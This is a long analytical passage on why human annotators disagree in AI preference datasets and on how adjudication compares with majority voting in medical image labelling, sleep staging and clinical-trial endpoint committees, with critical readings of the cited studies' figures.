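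Subject matter also affects agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Fleiss's kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. This pattern fits a scale that Kraus and Kroll use, which runs from tasks with an observable answer, such as counting words, to tasks that draw on people's own beliefs.

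The ceiling for a model trained on these labels is higher than the experts' overall agreement of 71.4%, which the researchers treat as a practical ceiling. As with the Reddit summaries, two people who each pick the popular answer 83% of the time agree on only about 72% of pairs, but a model that always picked that answer would match each of them 83% of the time.

| Dataset | Judgments per pair | Who was compared | Agreement before filtering |
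|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Usually 1 | Two annotators | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Usually 1 | Two contractors | 73% |
| Anthropic's chat data, 2022 | 1 | Crowd worker and researcher | 63% |
| HelpSteer2, direct comparisons, 2024 | 3 to 5 | Two annotators | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| MultiPref, 2024 | 4 | Two annotators | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Research reports, 2026 | 3 | Two experts | 71% |

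*LegalRewardBench* reports agreement of around 80%, but its developers measured this on a sample of pairs that had already passed a human check.

### What divides annotators

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with conflicting preferences from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each dataset by cause. The columns below show the main causes and add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several.

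| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) could be read in several ways. One answer described what such a server is like, and the other acted as one by printing a command prompt. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

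Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than annotator error, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The last row counts mistakes in the AI answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have seen and forgiven. None of the ten causes covers a careless choice by an annotator. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a researcher looking for an explanation would see one long answer and one short one and attribute the disagreement to length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, and they could have learned more by asking the annotators.

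Their experiments with reward models are more convincing. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs left out of training. The gap between the models' scores for the two answers was about as large when people were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's judgment, from which a Bradley-Terry model should in principle learn small gaps for divided pairs. The models apparently couldn't predict from the text of a new pair whether people would disagree about it. Borgohain and Mariathas had similar trouble predicting which AI answers would divide physicians.

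Unclear instructions are easier to test, because a developer can rewrite them and measure again. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, found that its researchers and annotators had different ideas of a "harmless" answer. They disagreed, for example, about whether an answer had to be correct to be harmless and how an AI should discuss gun control. After the researchers changed the criteria, agreement between the two groups rose by about 15%, a substantial effect, although it shows only that annotators moved closer to the researchers' definition.

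Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same annotators label the same pairs of answers in two ways. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Two students labelled each pair, once by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the answers or declaring no preference. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

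Rating answers and comparing them directly produced similar agreement. Two students reached the same verdict on 54% of pairs when researchers inferred the verdict from ratings (kappa 0.38) and on 59% when the students compared the answers (kappa 0.40). This is evidence against the common belief that people find it easier to compare answers than to rate them.

The students agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other. When the same student judged a pair in both the rating and comparison formats, the two verdicts matched on 60% of pairs and were opposite on 12%. Two different students chose opposite answers on 14% of pairs in the rating format and 19% in the comparison format. If stable differences in taste caused most of the disagreement, we would expect students to contradict themselves much less often than each other.

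Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared which items caused strong disagreement in the two formats and found little overlap (0.25, where 1 would mean the same items). They conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves. However, the measure understates the overlap. In the rating format, an item counted as ambiguous if two students scored one answer very differently, which can happen when a strict student and a lenient one prefer the same answer. With only two students per pair, chance also strongly affects which items look ambiguous.

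### Differences between people

PRISM collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on AI answers, to capture variety in human preferences. But as Jha points out, each person had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item. If people from two countries gave different scores, they may have wanted different things from an AI system, or they may have asked about different subjects.

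DICES is a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. In one part of it, more than 100 people judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations, so researchers can compare how different groups of people judged the same material. But they judged one conversation at a time, and people who disagree about whether an answer is safe may still agree about which of two answers is better.

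### Annotators who contradict themselves

Some PRISM annotators rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

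Ghafouri and colleagues then judged the likely cause of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They decided that in 25 cases the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to problems such as misreading, and only one to a real preference that had not yet settled.

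These shares cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't imply that 57% of PRISM's annotators had no preference. The researchers also inferred the causes from the content, without asking the annotators. Scores can also change when preferences don't, since someone who scores everything lower on Tuesday than on Monday may still put two answers in the same order.

The second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues studied, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For seven pairs of similar prompts rated by 100 people, they report that a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But they judged that four of the pairs differed in meaning, and a careful annotator should score those prompts differently. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than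 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. The scale's upper limit of 100 could instead explain the difference. Someone who gives every alarming prompt 100 will look both perfectly consistent and very strict, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Filtering by consistency could then favour people who give extreme scores over people who pay attention.

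Direct comparisons avoid some of these difficulties with scales. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The developers kept only the stronger preferences for testing models. The retest was small. It also offered "about the same" as an option, so some of the changes were presumably from a slight preference to none.

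### Several acceptable answers

An annotator with a weak preference may be choosing between two answers that are both good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by asking 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three AI answers to a prompt was acceptable, instead of making them choose one. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, which were based on subjects of local debate such as religion and language. Their example of the problem is the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is right if the question refers to the larger federation that includes Sabah and Sarawak.

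On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call this hidden consensus, because a method that rewards only the most popular answer would treat the other acceptable answers as rejected. When they required all three judges to accept an answer, the share of prompts with at least two acceptable answers fell to 21.5%.

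The 79% follows almost entirely from the overall acceptance rate of 65%. If people had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by a majority, and 18% would have had two or more accepted unanimously. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that different answers appealed to different cultural outlooks. The sample was also small, and the AI answers on sensitive subjects sometimes converged on the same cautious position.

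In 70% of cases in the study, a person found more than one answer acceptable. A preference comparison would have made that person choose one, and two people who accepted both answers could easily have chosen differently. A label recording that both answers were acceptable would have captured their agreement, but it would have missed any preference between the answers, which can be strong even when a person accepts both.

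In MultiPref, Jha found that disagreement was no more common when the two AI models were similar in quality. The experts' and crowd workers' overall labels differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the least closely matched. If near-equal answers caused most disagreement, one might expect more of it between closely matched models. But the gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two answers, because each model's answers vary in quality.

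### How much of the disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues provide the only direct breakdown of disagreement by cause. They found that factual errors or broken output contributed to disagreement on 14% to 24% of the pairs that divided annotators, and ambiguous prompts to disagreement on 20% to 22%. An annotator who learned of the factual error might withdraw the label, and one who knew what the user meant might change it. Allowing for pairs with both problems, perhaps a third of disagreement involves something that better information could settle.

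Most of the remaining disagreements concern style, and their causes can't be separated using the data. Annotators might split over length because they value detail differently, because the instructions never mentioned length, because someone chose carelessly, or because both answers were good and they had almost no preference. BeaverTails shows that better instructions can increase agreement, but its 15% figure comes from a different task and can't be applied to MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

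Repeated judgments suggest that settled values explain less of the disagreement than Zhang and colleagues believe. In the three-day retest, people changed their choice 32% of the time, more than the 27% to 29% of pairs on which different people disagreed in the InstructGPT, summary and research-report data. If those annotators were equally changeable, their disagreement could arise without any differences in values. Ten people are probably too few to support that conclusion, and the students who contradicted themselves had also switched from one question format to another. Still, both results make it unsafe to assume that a dissenting label records a lasting preference.

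The share of disagreement that comes from values could therefore be anywhere from almost none to more than half. To narrow that range, a study would at least need to have the same annotators compare the same general-purpose answers twice and then explain their choices. None of these studies did this.

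## Adjudication compared with voting in clinical data

In several medical studies, annotators labelled the same material alone, then had to explain their choices to one another where they differed. The final labels they produced can be compared with a majority vote of their initial labels. Discussion seems to have helped most when some annotators had overlooked something visible, such as a small haemorrhage or a broken rib. It helped less reliably when everyone had seen the same thing but disagreed about what to call it.

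### Three retina specialists

The three specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues first graded every photograph alone, so the researchers could calculate what a vote would have produced. On the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, the vote and the discussion gave the same grade 94% of the time. The 94% overstates how well voting worked, because most of the eyes were healthy. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate retinopathy or worse. Voting would have identified 185 of these, or 88.1%.

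| Who graded | Share of the 210 photographs caught |
|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Vote of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Each of three ophthalmologists alone | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |
| Vote of all six | 84.8% |

The specialists' vote labelled 22 of the 25 photographs it missed as completely healthy. It produced only 10 false alarms among the 1,603 photographs with mild disease or none.

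Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs and made it more severe on 97 of them. If the specialists had mainly disagreed about where one grade ends and the next begins, we would expect changes in both directions. It seems more likely that some specialists had overlooked a small detail, such as a tiny red dot, that was hard to deny once a colleague pointed to it.

The comparison with the ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, fits this explanation. The specialists' consensus was more severe than the ophthalmologists' vote on 63 of the 69 photographs with a missed microaneurysm, and milder on 33 of the 39 with a disputed artefact. On the other 30 photographs, both groups had seen the spot and differed only over whether it was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, and the consensus was more severe 16 times and milder 14 times.

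Adding voters didn't help. The vote of all six doctors missed 32 of the 210 photographs, seven more than the specialists' vote alone. One likely reason is that an even-numbered panel can tie. The doctors missed about 24% of the photographs on average. If their misses were independent and every tie went to the milder grade, the vote would miss about 15%, close to the actual result.

Krause and colleagues also found that adjudicated labels made it easier to see whether their software was improving. They measured performance as the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. When they gave the software sharper images and tested it on detecting mild or worse disease, this figure rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. Sharper images show small dots more clearly,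 but the software gets no credit for finding dots that are missing from the reference standard.

The researchers also make the larger claim that adjudicating a small set of photographs substantially improved the software. They used these photographs to choose its settings, and the set was only 0.22% of the size of the training set. But the team also added training photographs, raised the image resolution and switched to a newer model design, and it didn't compare the result with software tuned on majority-vote labels for the same photographs. The evidence is therefore stronger for adjudicating test labels than for adjudicating tuning labels.

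### Checking the consensus

The 88.1% figure treats the specialists' final consensus as the truth, so discussion scores 100% by definition. If one confident specialist had persuaded the other two to see disease that wasn't there, this measure would still count the vote as having missed disease in those photographs. The specialists also discussed only the photographs on which they differed, so a photograph still counts as healthy if all three overlooked the damage in it.

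Some grades may have changed because the specialists refined their definitions rather than because they corrected mistakes. The official grades leave grey areas, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages is moderate or severe, and the specialists agreed on more precise rules as they talked. A second vote under those rules might have come closer to the consensus. The software's scores don't show which explanation is right, since the finished version scored 0.986 against both the vote and the consensus for moderate or worse disease.

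One way to test a consensus is to see whether a second panel reaches the same one. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two panels with no members in common labelled the same 1,083 images, and the researchers measured agreement between the panels' labels with Krippendorff's alpha. The third column below gives the agreement when a panel's label is "present" if at least one of its three radiologists reports the finding.

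| Finding | Two radiologists | Any of three | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung (opacity) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

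For most findings, voting brought most of the improvement over a single radiologist. Discussion added a lot for fractures and oedema and very little for an enlarged heart. It made no real difference for opacity or a collapsed lung, although the researchers list collapsed lung among the findings that improved. Agreement on nodules fell slightly because one panel more often chose a third option, "hedge", which the researchers counted as "present".

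Disputes over fractures resembled those over the missed dots in the retina. In the panel whose disputes the researchers traced, every disputed fracture was finally labeled "present". But accepting a fracture whenever any radiologist reported one produced as much agreement between panels as discussion did. The same rule did badly on opacity, where the radiologists could all see the shadow but disagreed about whether it was infection, fluid or something else.

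Discussion can also settle a question of degree if someone finds a way to measure it. Most of one panel initially thought a patient's heart was a normal size. The dissenting radiologist measured its width against the width of the chest, and the others changed their minds.

The radiologists resolved 88% of their disputes within two rounds, but the two panels often reached different conclusions. After discussion, one panel still reported 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for every finding except fractures. On one X-ray, the first panel concluded that the patient had a collapsed lung and the second concluded that the patient did not, so one of them was wrong even after discussion.

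*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) found that grades from a majority vote were as repeatable as grades settled by a senior adjudicator. Readers with more than ten years' experience graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. The researchers ran three procedures more than once: a single reader, a majority vote of at least three readers, and two readers with a senior colleague to settle differences. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the vote.

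However, the vote left 11% of eyes without a grade, compared with 1.5% under the other two procedures. This may be because three readers using a 12-step scale can easily choose three different steps. Dropping those eyes probably raised the vote's kappa, much as discarding disputed pairs raised it for HelpSteer2. Domalpally and colleagues recommend the senior adjudicator because this method leaves so few eyes ungraded. Their figures measure whether a procedure gives the same grades when repeated, so a senior reader with a consistent bias would also score well.

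Different evidence, such as a biopsy or a later scan, would be a stronger test of a consensus label than a second opinion on the same image. Neither Krause and colleagues nor the X-ray researchers had either. The e-ROP study did have a separate source of evidence, according to slides from Prevent Blindness (2020), an American eye-health charity. Graders looked at photographs of premature babies' eyes, and doctors examined the babies in person for retinal disease serious enough to need referral. The two methods disagreed on 1,015 of 5,350 comparisons.

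In a consensus review of some of the disputed cases, reviewers often agreed with the graders who had seen only photographs over the doctor who had examined the patient, even though an in-person examination might seem the obvious reference standard. In 854 comparisons, the graders had reported serious disease and the doctor had not. Reviewers would have agreed with the graders in an estimated 70% of these. In the 161 opposite cases, they would have agreed with the doctor in an estimated 46.5%. If the reviewers were right, the doctors had missed about 600 cases. But the reviewers also worked from images, which may have biased them toward the graders.

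More information can improve labels in ways that discussion can't. In *The Influence of Ultra-Widefield Fluorescein Angiography on the Diagnosis and Management* (Scripsema, 2025), experts on diabetic eye disease saw an additional type of image, which uses an injected dye to show blood flow and leaks in the retina. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) rose from 0.29 to 0.44, and the share of disease cases they detected rose from 36% to 69%. When they saw the ordinary images, 40% of the experts had not asked for the dye images, yet 80% found them useful once they had them. Annotators may not know that they lack information, so discussion won't necessarily reveal the gap.

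### Retinal discussions online

Later retinal projects moved the discussion online, as the X-ray study did. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for 499 retinal photographs. Three specialists first labelled every photograph alone and agreed on 329. They then took turns reviewing each of the other 170. On each turn, a specialist looked at the photograph again, read any earlier comments, explained their reasoning in a text thread and changed their label if the discussion had persuaded them. The process stopped when all three agreed or when each had reviewed the photograph five times.

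In 2019, researchers tested this method against a face-to-face meeting. Five panels of three specialists graded the same number of photographs for diabetic retinopathy. One panel met in person, two discussed disputed photographs online, and two did so with a rubric based on the individual features that determine a grade. Agreement with the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.948 and 0.943 for the online panels without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it, so the rubric had no clear effect on the final grades. But panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree, probably because a specialist could see which feature a colleague had judged differently. Schaekermann likewise concludes in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* that the added structure made discussion more efficient without making it less reliable.

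The high kappas are good evidence that an online discussion can replace a meeting, but weaker evidence that either is better than a vote, because specialists agree on most retinal photographs before discussing them. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the vote alone had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the consensus, even though it missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases.

A discussion also leaves a written record, which a vote doesn't. Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether this record could help train less specialised eye-care professionals. They formed 36 pairs of disputed photographs, matching the photographs in each pair by the reason for the dispute and by their final labels. Ten professionals labelled one photograph from each pair and then received feedback. Some learned only which of their labels were wrong, while others could also read what the specialists had said about those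 photographs. All ten then labelled the second photograph from each pair.

Those who read the discussions reported a better understanding of why the correct labels were correct. Their accuracy improved significantly more than the other group's on one of four eye diseases. This is a modest result from a small group, but the training material took almost no extra work to produce because the specialists had already written the comments to settle disputes.

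### Sleep recordings

Sleep technologists divide a night's recording of a patient's brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second segments. They label each one as wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, from light (N1) to deep (N3). In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists label 1,920 segments alone. The technologists disagreed on 29%. The researchers picked 30 of the disputed segments and brought the technologists together to discuss them for as long as they liked. The technologists could declare a segment impossible to resolve, but they reached unanimous agreement on all 30.

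The majority vote was a poor guide to what the technologists decided in discussion. On the 30 discussed segments, kappa between the vote and the final labels was 0.54, which probably means that discussion overturned the majority on around a third of them. Across all 1,920 segments, one technologist agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with each other. On the discussed segments, however, kappa between this technologist's original labels and the final ones was 0.02, no better than chance. This technologist may have made more mistakes on the hard segments or given way more easily in discussion, but the labels can't be used to tell which.

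Before designing their own adjudication procedure, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) recorded 106 minutes of face-to-face discussion among technologists, as described in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. The technologists joked about one another's grading styles, and some decisions leaned toward whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. The same thing happened on a video call, although they had already met and may have carried over their earlier impressions. To reduce this influence, the researchers replaced speech with text, gave everyone a pseudonym and hid their qualifications.

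They then recruited 36 sleep experts and divided them into twelve panels of three, each assigned one patient's night. Each expert first labelled the whole night alone. The first expert on each panel then reviewed every disputed segment, looking at the three current labels. To keep or change a label, the expert had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the standard scoring manual and record how far the segment met each condition of the cited rules. For example, one rule requires rapid eye movements, low muscle tone in the chin and a particular pattern of brain waves for a segment to count as REM sleep. Experts could use an optional comment box to give reasons that the rules didn't cover. The second and third experts then did the same, and could also see the earlier reasons.

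The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments, or 44%. After three rounds, 1,667 remained unresolved. Discussion settled 63% of the disagreements, compared with all 30 in the face-to-face sessions. The two procedures differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. Each online expert had only one turn, so the first could not respond to the second or third, and more rounds would surely have settled more segments. Still, the gap is a reason to be suspicious when a group meeting in person resolves every disagreement.

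The odds that a dispute would remain unresolved were about 1.8 times as high when the panel mixed experts with more and less than five years' experience. They were 2.3 times as high when only some of the experts had used a frequency filter to view the segment, and 1.7 times as high when the brain waves changed a lot within the segment. Differences in how much the experts had magnified the signal made an initial disagreement more likely but had no clear effect on whether it lasted. This is consistent with the face-to-face sessions, where changing the display sometimes ended an argument at once.

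These odds are less certain than the thousands of segments suggest, because all the segments from one night came from one patient and one panel, so the study effectively compared twelve groups. For example, it found that disputes about patients with Parkinson's disease were harder to resolve, with odds 2.5 times those for healthy patients. But only three of the patients had Parkinson's, so a single stubborn panel could account for much of the difference.

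Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disagreement about particular features of the signal best explained why some disputes lasted. Disagreement about slow brain waves had by far the largest effect. This is plausible, since deep sleep is defined by how much of a segment the slow waves fill, and two experts can see the same waves and measure them differently. But the researchers' method of identifying these disagreements partly guarantees the result. They counted a feature as disputed if some experts on the panel had mentioned it in their reasons and others hadn't. Experts who end up with different labels have to cite different rules, which usually mention different features, so much of the association may come from the form the experts had to fill in.

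The discussions lowered the share of patients' sleep labelled as REM on average, with changes between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points. Doctors use this share to judge, among other things, whether treatment for sleep apnoea is working. The experts said that they trusted the final labels more than their own first ones, though one said of the experience, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." The study had no separate measure of how much REM sleep a patient had really had.

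### Keeping the split

For the 1,667 segments still in dispute, a majority vote would produce a label but hide the disagreement. Some of these segments may not have a single correct label. Schaekermann and colleagues point out in their face-to-face study that the brain can take minutes to move from one sleep stage to another, and that different parts of it can be in different stages at once. But the scoring rules require one label for every 30 seconds. Segments containing more than one stage were among the most common causes of disagreement in that study.

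The alternative is to keep the label distribution. Suppose that on each of 100 segments, or 50 minutes of sleep, two experts choose N1 and the third chooses REM. A majority vote records no REM sleep. The distribution gives REM a weight of one third, or about 17 minutes, and shows the doctor that the true figure is uncertain. A small but consistent minority can greatly change a measure that adds up many segments, such as the share of the night spent in REM.

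Individual graders' labels can also be useful for training. Schaekermann and colleagues describe work in which Melody Guan and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each grader of retinal photographs, then combined the models' predictions. The combined predictions matched the adjudicated labels better than those of a single model trained on majority votes. Schaekermann also used records of expert discussions to simulate AI assistants that flag ambiguous cases and explain why they are ambiguous. The assistants helped people decide which of the software's labels to check and which to trust.

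However, a distribution based on three first impressions is a poor measure of ambiguity. If a segment has one clear answer and each expert independently makes the same slip 10% of the time, the three will still split on 27% of such segments. Similarly, when two specialists overlooked a haemorrhage in a retinal photograph and the third saw it, the first grades would suggest that the eye was probably healthy. Discussion would remove many splits of this kind. Any split that remains after the annotators have seen each other's reasons is better evidence that the case is ambiguous, provided that they felt free to keep disagreeing.

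## Endpoint committees in clinical trials

Adjudication can change many labels without changing the conclusions drawn from them. Clinical trials provide good evidence on this because in many of them, local doctors and a central panel label the same patients. Researchers can then compare the trial's results using each set of labels.

A clinical trial counts events such as strokes or hospital admissions among patients who received a treatment and patients who did not. Doctors at each hospital first decide whether a patient had the event. A panel of specialists, called an endpoint committee, then reviews the records and makes the final decision without knowing whether the patient received the treatment.

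### What a committee does

The POINT trial tested whether adding clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, to aspirin would prevent major strokes and heart attacks in 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning attack. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the trial's committee worked. When doctors suspected an event, they uploaded the discharge summary, scan reports, laboratory results and a short account of the event. Software picked two specialists at random from the relevant field, and each classified the event alone. If they disagreed, a third specialist classified it, and if the third agreed with neither, the chair decided.

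A committee applies one definition to every patient, which should reduce random errors. It also prevents knowledge of the treatment from influencing the labels. A doctor who believes in a new drug might interpret a spell of weakness as a stroke in an untreated patient and as tiredness in a treated one. Such errors favour one group, so they don't cancel out as the trial grows.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured this bias in trials where some assessors knew which treatment each patient received and others did not. Assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36% on average, as measured by the odds ratio (the odds of the event in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group). *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues)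 later put the figure at 29% across 66 trials.

In the 2012 study, the exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients per trial. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, so most of their disagreements presumably cancelled out. An agreement rate doesn't show whether disagreements cancel out or all favour the new treatment.

### Trial results with and without the committee

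Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients, all with outcomes that required some judgment. For each trial, the reviewers divided the odds ratio from the local assessors' labels by the odds ratio from the committee's labels. A ratio below 1 would mean the treatment looked better under the local labels than under the committee's. The average ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

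*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports a similar ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) for 14 trials that counted strokes, alone or with other events. In POINT, local doctors recorded an event in 129 patients on clopidogrel and 170 on placebo, while the committee recorded 121 and 160. The committee lowered both counts by similar amounts, so the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events accumulate in the two groups, barely changed, from 0.76 with the doctors' labels to 0.75 with the committee's.

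The committee and the doctors agreed on 91% of these events overall, but on only 58% of deaths from blocked blood vessels. The reporting form didn't list such deaths as an option, so the researchers had to infer what the doctors would have chosen. Correcting the form would have been better than adjudicating the deaths.

These audits may underestimate what committees contribute. The hospital doctors may have taken more care because they knew somebody would check their labels, which Godolphin and colleagues call a "policing effect". Another 74 stroke trials might have qualified for their analysis but didn't supply enough data. Many committees also review only the events that hospitals report, so comparing the two sets of labels can't reveal strokes the hospitals missed.

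### PARAGON-HF

*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared committee and investigator labels in seven trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital admissions for heart failure. Admissions are harder to classify because breathlessness has many causes and a patient may be admitted for several reasons.

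The treatment effects were usually similar with either set of labels. The exception was PARAGON-HF, which tested the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan in 4,822 patients. Its result was borderline with the committee's labels and nominally positive with the local doctors' labels. It was also positive when experts reviewed the admissions again under less strict criteria.

The committee may have been too strict. It made nearly 92% of its rejections in PARAGON-HF because it lacked documents showing that the admission met the definition. Of the patients whose first reported admission the committee confirmed, 27.9% later died, compared with 26.5% of those whose admission it rejected and 10.7% of those with no reported admission. Rejected admissions were therefore also linked to a higher risk of death, but this doesn't prove that heart failure caused the admissions, since people with heart failure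 who enter hospital for any reason are more likely to die. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, so it had an interest in the more favourable reading.

Strict review also made estimates less precise. When Wandel and colleagues used local doctors' reports of heart failure admissions instead of the committees' decisions, the variance of the estimated effect was typically 24% lower, because there were more events to count. A developer who drops every disputed preference comparison similarly risks losing precision.

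### Random errors and one-sided errors

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, simulated how many labelling errors it takes to change a trial's result. They took the committee's labels from real trials and altered them in the treatment's favour, adding events to the control group and removing them from the treated group. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, changing the labels of 2.1% to 6% of participants was enough to make the estimated effect differ significantly from the one based on the committee's labels. Across all the trials they altered, kappa between the altered labels and the committee's was still 0.65 to 0.85, which many researchers would call "substantial" or better.

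They then simulated random errors in blinded trials, where errors should be equally common in both groups. In one scenario with 5,000 patients, 20% had an event and the treatment reduced the risk by 18%. The benefit stayed statistically significant until 64.9% of the events were misclassified.

The contrast between 2% to 6% and 64.9% is smaller than it looks, because the first range is a share of all participants and the second is a share of events, which only a fifth of participants had. The 649 misclassified events correspond to 13% of participants. The simulation also removed events without adding false ones, and the criterion was whether a real benefit lost significance, not whether the estimate changed. The table below applies a similar significance test to several kinds of error in a trial of the same size.

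| Errors in a trial of 5,000 patients | Consequence | Patients mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Random missed events | A real benefit loses significance | 649 (13%) |
| Random errors in both directions | A real benefit loses significance | About 900 (18%) |
| Errors that all favour the treatment | A useless treatment appears to work | 56 (1.1%) |

In the last row, each group truly has 500 events, but adding 28 false events to the control group and removing 28 real ones from the treated group is enough to produce a significant difference. One-sided errors are much more dangerous, even with a common denominator.

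In *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes*, Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in simulated cancer trials with 150 patients. For some patients, they moved the recorded date of the cancer's progression by four weeks. When the true hazard ratio was 0.75, shifting 20% of the dates in the treatment's favour produced an average estimate of 0.60. Random shifts reduced the chance of detecting the benefit only from 38% to 32%.

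The formulas of Kahan and colleagues imply that random errors still make a real benefit harder to detect. These errors matter most in small trials and trials with rare events.

### The price of a correction

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*, estimated what committees cost, including specialists' time, payments and the work of preparing records. The total ranged from £2,733 to £135,627 per trial and exceeded £100,000 in three of the nine. In two trials the committee changed no outcomes. In the other seven, the average cost per corrected outcome was £2,295.

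That average gives every trial equal weight. Dividing the total cost of all nine trials by their 303 corrections gives about £1,600. Reviewing an event cost about £94, but the committees changed only 6% of the 5,174 events they reviewed, so most of the money went on events they left unchanged. These are rough estimates, because the researchers assumed a standard £40 of administrative work per event and some of the trials were decades old. They also counted every change as a correction, which assumes that the committee was right.

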